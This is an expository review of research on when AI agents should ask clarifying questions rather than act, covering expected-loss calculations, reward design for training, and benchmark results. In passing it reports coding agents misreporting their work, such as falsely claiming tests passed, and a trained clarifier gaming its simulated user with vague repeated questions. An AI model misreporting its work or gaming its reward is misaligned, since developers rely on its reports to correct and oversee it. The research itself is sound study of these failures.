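REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask at any point. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call this a handicap. It may also have helped, because an agent that asks everything first can't pour the milk and then find out that the person avoids dairy. ADAPT had no corrections, so it doesn't test acting first and being corrected.

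REVOIR also has the weaknesses of one-step lookahead. In both experiments, a language model played the user. In a further test, the simulated user deflected one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR didn't account for such replies, but it still had the highest accuracy without corrections on both Llama models.

### When nobody objects

Acting first relies on the user to notice mistakes. Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 5 if the developer notices it and 100 if they don't, and asking a question causes a loss of 3. If the agent is 80 per cent confident, acting first has a lower expected loss than asking only if the developer notices more than about 89 per cent of mistakes. If they notice half, the expected loss from acting first is 10.5.

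People may miss more errors than simulated users do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people from their university to read conversations, along with a note of what the user had meant, and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied the user. The readers agreed with the simulated user on 64 of the 71 answers it accepted but on only 8 of the 18 it rejected. In six of the disagreements, the readers accepted an answer that looked satisfactory but contradicted the note. An agent that treats silence as approval will therefore sometimes be wrong.

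In real coding sessions, most of the mistakes that people notice seem to be easy to fix. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions where a developer objected to something the agent did. In 90.5 per cent of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44 per cent involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 0.07 per cent, or 11 episodes, involved damage that was hard to reverse. If all mistakes were like these, agents should usually act first.

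But the count includes only mistakes that a developer noticed and mentioned in the chat. Among the episodes with a visible fix, the agent corrected itself in 3 per cent, and 91 per cent were fixed only after the developer objected. In 22.6 per cent of all episodes, the agent had misreported its work, for example by claiming that a test had passed. Misreporting is especially harmful when an agent acts first, because developers rely on its reports to decide whether anything needs correcting.

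Some faults don't show in the result. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users objected to or interrupted the agent in half of all turns. Yet when agents wrote nearly all the code, it introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves. A developer can approve a program after seeing it work and learn about a vulnerability only after an attack.

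Even a correction that arrives may come too late. Gulati and colleagues found that, on long tasks, agents did worse when they received missing information after the halfway point than when they never received it. By then, a correction may mean redoing hours of work based on the wrong assumption. If that raises the loss from each correction from 5 to 60, the expected loss from acting first at 80 per cent confidence is 12, and the agent should ask. It could also show the developer an early result while a correction would still take little work.

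The correction may be mistaken. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) studies household agents whose users sometimes correct them with false claims, and proposes checking such claims against the surroundings before acting on them. An agent can check a developer's claim that a database is empty, but it can't check "that isn't the one I meant" in the same way, because that claim is about the developer's intent.

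Correction cannot undo an irreversible action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate relies on classifications by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Experienced users of the company's coding agent seem to let it act first and correct it afterwards. They approve all actions automatically in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users, but they also interrupt the agent in 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

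A designer can often make an action reversible for a while. Suppose deleting the wrong database does 50 of lasting damage, and the agent is 80 per cent sure which one to delete. If the deletion is permanent, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.2 × (5 + 50) = 11, which is more than the loss of 3 from asking, so the agent should ask. If the system keeps deleted databases for 30 days and the developer has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a mistake in that time, the expected loss falls to 0.2 × (5 + 0.1 × 50) = 2, and the agent can go ahead without asking.

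## Can a model be trained to make this trade-off?

Calculating the value of information during a conversation is slow. Dong and colleagues' method needs many model calls for every decision, and someone still has to set the stakes and the penalty for asking by hand. Training could do most of this work in advance. The model would practise on thousands of requests, with rewards based on the value of its questions, and then decide whether to ask as part of writing its reply.

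Whether a model learns this trade-off depends largely on the reward. SAGE-Agent's training signal, for example, included neither the stakes nor the user's time. Reflection-DPO, the fine-tuned agent that REVOIR beat, asked far more questions than REVOIR did.

### How the reward shapes the policy

Suppose a designer trains an agent on requests like the one about the two databases. The agent is 90 per cent sure of A, a wrong deletion loses 100, a question costs the user 2, and users who answer are always right. The designer could score the agent in several ways:

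| What the reward counts | Acting | Asking | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes only, and a user answers | −10 | 0 | Ask whenever there is any doubt |
| Mistakes and questions, and a user answers | −10 | −2 | Ask when the chance of error is above 2% |
| Mistakes only, and nobody answers | −10 | −100 | Never ask |

When asking carries no penalty, the agent should ask even if it is 99.9 per cent sure. If users sometimes answered wrongly, it would also learn to repeat its questions. When nobody answers, a question leaves the task unfinished, which counts here as a failure. The agent should then guess even if it has only a 50–50 chance of being right, because a guess loses only 50 on average. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* attributes models' weakness at clarification partly to ordinary training, which mostly teaches them to answer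 questions rather than judge when to ask one.

Training with a penalty of 2 per question gives the right policy only while 2 is the right penalty. If the developer goes into a meeting and the right penalty rises to 20, the agent will still ask when its chance of error is only 3 per cent, because nothing in its input reflects the change. To prevent this, the designer has to vary the penalty during training and state it in the prompt.

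The model must also ask some questions during training. GRPO, the method used to train SAGE-Agent's models, can only reinforce responses that the model writes, so if none of them contains a question, the model learns nothing about asking.

### Rewarding answers that help

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe CIGAsk, a way of training models to ask about unclear questions. Their main test is PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. In one example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model can ask up to three questions, and GPT-4o plays a user who knows which year they mean. The total reward is

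F1 + 0.3 × (sum of IG over the questions) + bonus

F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one. IG is the "counterfactual information gain" of a question. It compares the conversation with the same conversation after removing the user's reply:

IG = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, supplies both probabilities. Suppose it gives the 2019 figure a probability of 0.4 before it sees the user's reply and 0.9 after the user names the year. IG is then log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81, which adds 0.24 to the reward. Asking "Could you provide more context?" would add almost nothing to the reward if the user just repeated the request.

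This reward is closer to the value of information than a reward for becoming more certain about the user's intent would be, because the model gets nothing for a reply that has no bearing on the answer. But it still gets 0.12 for a reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9, even though it would have given the same answer without that reply.

The bonus depends on whether the request is labelled ambiguous or clear in the dataset. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gains nothing for answering one directly. If a request has probability a of being ambiguous, the expected bonus is 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) for asking and −0.3a for answering. The bonus therefore favours asking when a is above one-third. Changing the size of the bonus does not change this threshold.

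These are the results on 1,952 PACIFIC questions for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | F1 | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Plus F1 reward | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Plus F1 reward and IG | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Plus F1 reward and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

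When trained with the F1 reward alone, the model hardly asked any questions. In theory it should have learned to ask all the time, because a user answered its questions and only badly formed ones were penalized. It probably didn't because it started from a model that never asked, so training had few questions to reinforce.

The bonus made the model ask, while IG mainly improved the questions. This fits how CIGAsk applies IG. It scores each question against others from the same group of attempts, which makes good questions more likely than poor ones but does little to make the model ask more often.

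Full CIGAsk still asked too often. Only 16 per cent of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so about three-fifths of the requests it asked about were clear. The same training method worked better with Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3 per cent of ambiguous requests and 3.1 per cent of clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

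Good training also needs a simulated user that answers sensibly. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in that role with a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of ambiguous requests that CIGAsk asked about fell to 46.2 per cent. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller model's reply matched the intent it was supposed to have only once.

No experiment tested whether CIGAsk adjusts to a new cost or new stakes, and the prompt contains neither. With the original bonus of 0.3, it asked a question on 87.3 per cent of ambiguous requests. Retrained versions asked on 68.1 per cent with a bonus of 0.1 and 78.9 per cent with a bonus of 0.5. So even a designer willing to retrain the model couldn't simply raise or lower the bonus to make it ask more or less often.

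### A small model that asks on the agent's behalf

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* leaves the agent as it is and trains a separate *clarifier*, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and either puts a question to the user or stays silent. Its reward for a question is

R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

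where the goal is a written description of what the user wants and L is its length in tokens (words or parts of words). Silence earns zero.

In one example, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of trainers. Asking how they wanted to pay revealed a gift card number and scored 0.65. Asking them to confirm the size and colour they had already given scored −0.05, because the extra text made the goal slightly less predictable. The formula includes no penalty for asking, but this effect slightly penalises useless questions.

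Early in training, the clarifier learned to keep asking vaguely whether there was anything else the user would like to provide, because the simulated user revealed the next part of its goal each time. The researchers then switched to a stricter simulated user that answers such questions with "No, that's all."

The clarifier was trained on 500 retail conversations and tested on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, success rose from 16.5 to 18.3 per cent on retail tasks (about two more tasks) and from 14.3 to 17.3 per cent on airline tasks (one or two more). The untrained clarifier didn't help, and it asked 4.2 questions per task, compared with 1.3 after training. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent.

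These agents often failed for reasons other than missing information. Even when the user gave Qwen3-8B the whole goal at the start, it succeeded only 18 per cent of the time on average, about the same as with the clarifier.

In another test, the researchers varied the maximum number of questions. Average success rose from about 15 per cent with no questions to over 21 per cent at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell. The score didn't penalise questions, so the extra ones must have made the agent perform worse. An ideal decision maker could have ignored the extra answers, but a language model has to read every earlier exchange, and the researchers think the redundant ones distracted it.

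The airline tasks show that the clarifier can handle a new kind of task, but nobody tested it when questions were more or less of a burden to the user, or when the stakes were higher. It has no input for either the burden or the stakes. A limit on questions can stop it from asking too often, but can't make it save its questions for when a mistake would be serious.

### Telling the model the costs

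Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, put the costs and the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Their agent gets its information from the environment, by running tests or searching documents, and never asks a user anything. The work is therefore relevant to the general trade-off but not to how an agent should treat people.

The first test used a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can guess immediately or check a box first, but checking multiplies any later reward by a discount factor. If the probabilities are 4, 68 and 28 per cent and the discount factor is 0.2, guessing the most likely box gives an expected reward of 0.68, while checking it first gives 0.19. Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94 per cent of puzzles when it saw the probabilities and could reason before answering, and in 20 per cent when it saw the probabilities but could not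 reason.

In a more realistic task, the agent must read a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or tabs separate the columns. It can test one detail of the format at a time, or run its code and see whether it works. The reward is

R = d_u^U × d_c^C if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

where U is the number of tests, C is the number of times the agent runs its code, and d_u and d_c are the discounts. If both discounts are 0.9, two tests and one run leave a reward of 0.9³ = 0.73. The file's name gives hints about its format, and a small separate model turned these into probabilities for the prompt.

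| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No training, no probabilities | 0.229 |
| No training, with probabilities | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning, no probabilities | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning, with probabilities | 0.268 |

Without the probabilities, the trained agent always ran a test before trying its code, even when the penalty for running the code was small. The penalties were in its prompt and determined its reward, but it didn't learn to use them for this choice. With the probabilities, it tried the code first more often when that penalty was small. This makes sense, because an agent can't weigh a penalty against a risk without a usable estimate of the risk.

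The gain from 0.259 to 0.268 is small, though, and was statistically significant only when running the code reduced the reward no more than a test did. When Ding and colleagues gave the agent confident but wrong probabilities, its reward fell to 0.203, which was lower than with no probabilities.

So this agent does respond to costs, but the test used the same four ratios between the two costs as the training. The stakes never changed, and they couldn't have affected the agent's choices under this reward, because a discount of 0.9 removes a tenth of the reward whether a correct answer is worth 1 or 1,000. A question doesn't become more of a burden to a developer when the database is more valuable, so using this kind of discount to train an agent to question users would remove the effect that the stakes should have on whether it asks.

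### Costs the model hasn't seen

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, tested new costs with an agent that does question a (simulated) user. Their reward subtracts the costs instead of multiplying by them:

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. The model's prompt includes α and β, which change from one conversation to the next. The model can answer directly, ask one question, or cover several interpretations in a longer answer. Asking is worthwhile when the question is expected to add more than α points of accuracy.

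The training method samples many conversations and teaches the model to imitate the good ones. To choose which course of action to teach, Berant and colleagues average the loss of each one over all the possible interpretations of the request. If they instead chose the best conversation for each request, the model would learn to guess, because in the database example a lucky guess loses 0, while even a perfectly handled question loses 2.

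On a set of ambiguous trivia questions, the trained model, Gemma 2 9B, adjusted its behaviour in the right direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training, asked more as questions became more expensive:

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

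Gemini 3 Flash moved in the right direction without special training, so newer models may need less of it. When given values of α that it hadn't seen, the trained model asked at rates between those for the neighbouring values from training.

The model learned to ask less on average when the penalty for asking was higher, but it was much less reliable at choosing which questions to drop. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best course of action, the model made the right change 45 per cent of the time on the trivia questions and 62 per cent on PACIFIC.

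These policies also make Li and colleagues' comparison harder to interpret. With the same underlying model, CIGAsk asked a question in response to 81.3 per cent of ambiguous PACIFIC requests, while the steerable model did so for 42.9 per cent. But the lower figure is an average that includes conversations with a 20-point penalty for each question, where not asking was often correct.

Berant and colleagues kept the stakes fixed by making every correct answer worth 100. But the best policy under their reward depends only on the ratio of costs to stakes, so dividing both α and β by ten has the same effect on it as making a correct answer worth ten times as much. A designer could use the cost settings to tell the model that a deletion is riskier than a choice of font. Somebody would still have to work out the right settings for each request, because the model learned to follow costs given in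 its prompt, not to infer from the request how much a mistake would matter.

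## Do people and trained agents ask more when an error costs more?

If people and agents follow the rule (1 − p)L > c, they should ask more when they are less sure what the user wants, more when a mistake would lose more, and less when the question is a bigger burden. Because the rule multiplies the chance of a mistake by the loss, uncertainty should also matter most when a mistake would lose a lot. For example, if the chance of deleting the wrong database rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the expected loss grows by 1.5 when a mistake loses 10 and by 150 when it loses 1,000.

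An agent can fit some of these predictions by responding to cue words, without weighing the stakes against the cost of asking. An agent that asks whenever a request contains the word "delete" will look sensitive to the stakes, and one that stops asking whenever a prompt calls the user "busy" will look sensitive to the cost of asking. To rule this out, an experiment has to keep the words the same and change the numbers, preferably past the point where the best choice switches between asking and proceeding.

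### What people do

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested the predictions on people. In their first experiment, 125 participants read short scenes. For example, a customer asked a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had two or four drinks in each of two categories, such as cocktails and soft drinks. The customer was either equally likely to want each category or almost certain to want one of them. Participants could list all the drinks, list one category, or ask what the customer wanted.

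With the long menu, uncertainty about the customer raised the odds of a clarifying question almost fivefold, with a plausible range of twofold to twelvefold. With the short menu, uncertainty made no clear difference, and people listed everything instead. The theory predicts this interaction, although here the burden comes from the safe option, reciting eight drinks, rather than from a mistake.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the pattern with expected regret, or EVPI. In their model, listing one category is worth 1 if the customer wants it and 0 otherwise. Listing everything is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the burden of the long answer. The bartender works out the regret of the best available answer and asks with probability

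P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (regret − c)))

Here c is the regret at which asking becomes more likely than not, and τ sets how sharply people switch. The fitted values were 0.18 for c and 3.6 for τ, with a δ of 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one. Putting these averages into the formulas gives roughly the following:

| Menu | Customer's preference | Best answer without asking | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
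|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Unclear | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |
| Long | Fairly clear | List the likely category | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short | Unclear | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short | Fairly clear | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |

The model matched how often people asked, and it predicted the data better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the burden of a long answer. It was less accurate about which answer people gave when they didn't ask, partly because they favoured whichever category the scene mentioned last. The predicted rate of asking also changes very little with regret. With no regret at all, the model would still predict a question about a third of the time, while under the decision rule people would never ask. People seem to ask more when regret is higher, but regret doesn't seem to explain most of their questions.

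The second experiment is closer to an agent's situation, and its results fit the theory less well. Another 120 people received instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Mistakes ranged from trivial ones, like opening the wrong cabinet, to serious ones, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask, to act, or to do something else.

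Having two options instead of one raised the rating for asking by 20 points, but a third option did not raise it further. This is consistent with the rule, because the third option only raises the chance of guessing wrong from 50 to 67 per cent, and anyone who finds 50 per cent too risky would already ask when there are two.

The effect of the stakes is harder to explain. Serious consequences raised the rating for asking by only 4.5 points. Uncertainty raised it by 21.2 points when mistakes were serious and by 18.6 when they were trivial. Tsvilodub and colleagues say both experiments support the predicted interaction, but each of those estimates could be off by about five points, so a difference of 2.6 points is very weak evidence for it. People may simply ask "Which cabinet?" when they see more than one cabinet. Or they may be correctly weighing the burden of asking against the consequences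 of a mistake. Asking a friend in the same room takes a second, which would make a question worthwhile even for a trivial mistake. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it never varied how burdensome it was to ask.

The ratings for acting fell as options were added, first by 26 points and then by 8. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as a sign that people first decide whether they know enough and only then compare actions. Some of the decline may come from the rating method. Each cabinet had its own slider, so a person happy to open any of them at random would naturally rate each one lower when there were three than when there were two.

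### Asking or shooting in Battleship

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, compared people and language models in a version of Battleship where a "captain" looks for hidden ships on an 8 × 8 board. On each turn, the captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a "spotter", who can see the whole board. The captain has up to 15 questions and 40 shots. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and three models played the same boards.

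People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game, several early on and some later. Llama-4-Scout, a weaker model, asked nearly all 15 at the start, before it had learned anything from shooting. Nearly a fifth of its questions had answers it could already have worked out, and GPT-4o did little better.

Grand and colleagues then gave the weaker models an explicit rule based on one-step lookahead. The software estimates the chance that the best shot will hit, both now and after hearing the answer to the best question. If the second chance multiplied by 0.95 is still higher than the first, the captain asks the question. Otherwise, the captain shoots. For example, if the chance is 40 per cent now and would be 50 per cent after a question, the captain asks, because 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. If the question would raise the chance only to 42 per cent, the captain shoots, because 0.95 × 42 = 39.9. With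 this rule, the models spread out their questions much as people did. Together with better methods for choosing questions and shots, the rule raised Llama-4-Scout's score from 0.37 to 0.76 out of 1, and the model then beat human players in about four out of five comparisons.

The game put almost no penalty on questions, which didn't count as shots or lower the score, so the results don't establish that people and GPT-5 weigh the downside of asking and Llama-4-Scout doesn't. A captain who cared only about winning had no reason to leave seven questions unused while ships were still hidden, and human pairs who asked more also scored higher. The timing of questions is better evidence of skill, because a question saved for later can build on what the shots have revealed. Missing a shot was always equally bad, so we can't tell from this game whether anyone asks more when errors are worse.

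### Telling an agent that the user is busy

Pu and colleagues built LHAW, their benchmark, by deleting details from tasks that agents could otherwise do or partly do. They ran agents on each shortened task to see whether the missing detail mattered. The result was 285 variants, covering general tool use, office work and coding. Agents could call a tool that put questions to a simulated user. The table shows how often each model asked at least one question, and how many percentage points access to the user added to its success rate over three attempts:

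| Model | Tool use | Office work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% (+32) | 87% (+6.5) | 81% (+22) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% (+31) | 48% (+7.1) | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% (+32) | 79% (+5.9) | 11% (0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% (+26) | 18% (+4.8) | 12% (+4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% (+21) | 32% (+4.2) | 0% (−1) |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models too little. On tool use, they seem right about GPT-5.2. It asked about 1.7 questions per attempt and Claude Opus 4.5 about 0.8, for nearly the same improvement. On the benchmark's efficiency measure, GPT-5.2 gained 0.07 points per question and Sonnet 0.17. But in coding, asking questions raised GPT-5.2's score from 69 to 91 per cent, the best result of any model, while Sonnet barely asked and stayed at 79. Whether GPT-5.2 asked too many questions there depends on how much each one burdens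 the developer, which LHAW doesn't specify.

A language model also checked the conversations for faults. It flagged needless questions in 38 per cent of the GPT-5.2 attempts it checked, and missing questions in 31 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's and 27 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's. It checked only attempts with at least one question, so these figures leave out the clearest cases of asking too little, where the agent should have asked but never did.

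To vary the cost of asking, Pu and colleagues added a note about the user to Sonnet 4.5's prompt. One note described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer. Another described someone who was working on other things but available. The last described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks, the results were:

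| User in the prompt | Questions asked | Gain in partial progress (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 266 | 25.6 |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy | 124 | 16.7 |

Sonnet asked less than half as often when the user was busy, as predicted. On its own, this result could mean that Sonnet was following instructions, since the notes included them alongside descriptions of the user; the note about the waiting supervisor, for example, ended with "Do not guess."

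Sonnet asked 47 per cent as many questions but kept 65 per cent of the gain. Dropping questions at random should have kept only about 47 per cent, so it seems to have dropped the less useful ones first. It also asked far more when the missing detail was essential. The average ranged from 0.99 questions per attempt for essential details and a waiting user to 0.22 for details that agents could infer and a busy user. Sonnet must have used some judgement about what matters, even if the instruction to ask less was given to it. No note mentioned the stakes of a particular task, so that half of the trade-off is untested.

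More recent models also follow instructions about when to check. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits, found that agents asked a question in 78 per cent of cases where the user wanted to review an action first, mostly to confirm the action. When the user told them to act, they asked in 16 per cent. On information-finding tasks without such an instruction, where users often left out requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0 per cent of cases with an omission, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, and no other model in more than 5 per cent.

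### A price on every question

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) quantify the penalty for asking. Their agent builds structures from coloured blocks by following instructions that sometimes leave out a colour or a number. An instruction might ask for a red stack of three blocks and then just "a yellow stack" beside it. A listener would usually assume that the second stack has three blocks too. That assumption is always right when the speaker is "Pragmatic Pia", but wrong for eight of the 12 incomplete instructions when the speaker is "Literal Lisa". After every attempt the agent sees the structure the speaker wanted, so it can learn which speaker the assumption works for.

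A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and a question loses 5. The gap between right and wrong is 20 points, so the agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − 5/20, or 75 per cent. These are the totals for the 12 incomplete instructions from each speaker, assuming the agent builds everything else correctly:

| Policy | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 60 | 60 |
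| Never ask and make the usual assumption | 120 | −40 |

The best policy is to learn quickly that Pia needs no questions and that Lisa needs one every time. None of the three models came close to this. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.25 questions with Pia and none with Lisa, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 11.75 and 12.00, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 8.50 and 9.50. The averages and accuracy figures are consistent with only four games per model, so Claude's extra question with Lisa means little, but the difference between GPT-5.1 and Gemini is too large to be chance.

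Failing to notice the difference between the speakers doesn't explain this. In a version of the game without questions, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. For incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. Yet GPT-5.1 was the only model that never used its confidence to decide whether to ask.

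In a pilot with no penalty for questions, models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. Once each question lost 5 points, GPT-5.1 practically stopped asking, while Gemini continued. Each reaction suits only one of the two speakers, Pia and Lisa. This makes the experiment a good test of whether an agent weighs the risk, because Pia and Lisa leave out the same kinds of detail, and an agent that responds only to the missing detail will treat them alike.

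Bila and colleagues compare the models with people from an earlier study of the same game, who asked questions on 37.1 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 per cent of Pia's. People did adapt, but only modestly, by about two extra questions in a block of 20 instructions. The comparison with the models is also loose. It covers only the half of the sample (40 participants) who asked at least one question. They received no reply and lost no points by asking, so they were expressing doubt more than seeking information.

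### Changing only the numbers

The most direct test changes the payoffs and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) did this with multiple-choice exams. The prompt stated how many points a right answer would earn and a wrong one would lose, and the model could decline to answer for 0 points. Declining differs from asking because nobody then supplies the answer, as with Chow's rule for rejecting an input, but the model still chooses between a gamble and a safe option. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the model should answer only when it is more than 89 per cent sure. If a right answer earns 8 and a wrong one loses 1, 11 per cent is enough, so even a random guess among four options is worthwhile.

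In the most extreme setting, models earned nothing for a right answer and lost a point for a wrong one, so declining was always best. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they declined only 6 to 42 per cent of the time. In the opposite setting, where wrong answers carried no penalty, they still declined some questions.

The models could do the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with a plain gamble, such as picking one of four boxes, the same models declined 93 to 99 per cent of the time in the setting where declining was always the right choice. They failed only when they had to answer a question, judge their own confidence and compare payoffs together.

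Splitting the work into three separate prompts helped a lot. With a penalty of 8, GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05. A model that declined every question would have scored 0. Even with separate prompts, the six models' average score was above 0 on only one of the three exams, by about 0.01. Describing the three steps in a single prompt gave no consistent benefit. When the penalty was small, separate prompts made scores slightly worse because models declined too often.

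These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and only two of those tested, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were built to reason at length. Those two also needed the separate prompts. Later work suggests that newer models have the same problem. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models hardly changed how often they declined as the penalty for errors rose, even when the prompt told them to take their uncertainty into account, so they lost more and more avoidable points on hard questions. *I-CALM* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5 mini. At first, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and declining earned 0.4, so the model should have answered only when it was at least 70 per cent sure, but 41.8 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong. When the penalty rose to 100, the required confidence rose to 99.4 per cent, but 42.5 per cent of its answers were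 still wrong.

GPT-5 mini did respond when declining earned more. With a reward of 40 for declining, its share of wrong answers fell to 28.5 per cent, although it should have stopped answering altogether. Its behaviour barely changed when every payoff was multiplied by the same factor, which is correct. The reward for declining seems to act as a cue to decline, while the penalty for a mistake, which sets the stakes, has almost no effect.

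Some models do respond to instructions about risk. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), Kumaran and colleagues found that large models declined to answer more often as the prompt required more confidence, but didn't follow the stated threshold. GPT-4o, for example, declined 47 per cent of questions when the required confidence was only 10 per cent.

Results are even worse when the safe option is to seek help. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models could answer exam questions alone or consult an expert of stated accuracy for a stated deduction in points. The experiment covered 2,291 questions and 54 combinations of accuracy and deduction. All seven models asked more when they were less confident, as they should. But raising the deduction made five of them ask more at every level of confidence. When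 the deduction was 0.8 points, no model should ever have asked, but they asked between 20 and 96 per cent of the time.

The expert's accuracy had just as little influence. In one comparison, a more accurate expert should have raised asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but four models asked slightly less. The models seem to be responding to a cue, since mentioning a cost of any size may draw attention to the option of asking. This may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the cost of asking rose in the experiments by Berant and colleagues. The largest models may do better, because those in the help-seeking study include versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small next to the leading commercial systems.

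*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* found the same insensitivity in its robots. It raised the stated cost of a question from 1 to 10, although the robot should have stopped asking once the cost passed about 5.3. One model asked every time at every cost. Another, Cosmos, asked in 11 per cent of episodes when the prompt gave it a decision rule and in 89 per cent when the prompt listed the costs, but the size of the cost made no difference. The decision rule backfired because Cosmos always stated a confidence of 100 per cent. *DelegationBench* (2026), in which ten models chose whether to act or check first, likewise found that the same change of wording could make some models check more and others check less.

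More reasoning doesn't obviously help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models spent extra effort on their answers instead of on whether to ask. Taking the decision away from the model is more promising. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* used software to compare the model's stated confidence with the threshold for the current penalty and decline for the model. This improved scores, which suggests that the stated confidence contained useful information that the model wasn't using. A developer could do the same for an agent by having ordinary code compare (1 − p)L with c. This would still fail for a model like Cosmos, whose stated confidence never changes.

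### Coding agents in everyday use

Errors in real work can have consequences beyond lost exam points. In data from 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and interprets the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty.

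This only loosely fits the first prediction, that asking rises with uncertainty. Complex tasks leave more room for doubt, but they also usually have more steps at which to ask and more work to lose if something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments, and that features such as a planning mode affect how often it stops.

A count of pauses also mixes several kinds of question. In Anthropic's breakdown of why Claude stopped, 35 per cent of pauses were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21 per cent to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13 per cent to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12 per cent to request passwords or access, and 11 per cent to seek approval. Requests for access and approval don't depend on doubt about what the user wants, so a higher rate of stopping needn't mean more doubt.

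Anthropic estimated the risk of agents' actions on a scale from 1 to 10, but for a different dataset of single actions taken through its API, where it couldn't follow a whole session. The study therefore doesn't show whether Claude Code is more likely to stop before deleting a database than before renaming a file.

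## Do trained agents ask about the facts that would change their decision?

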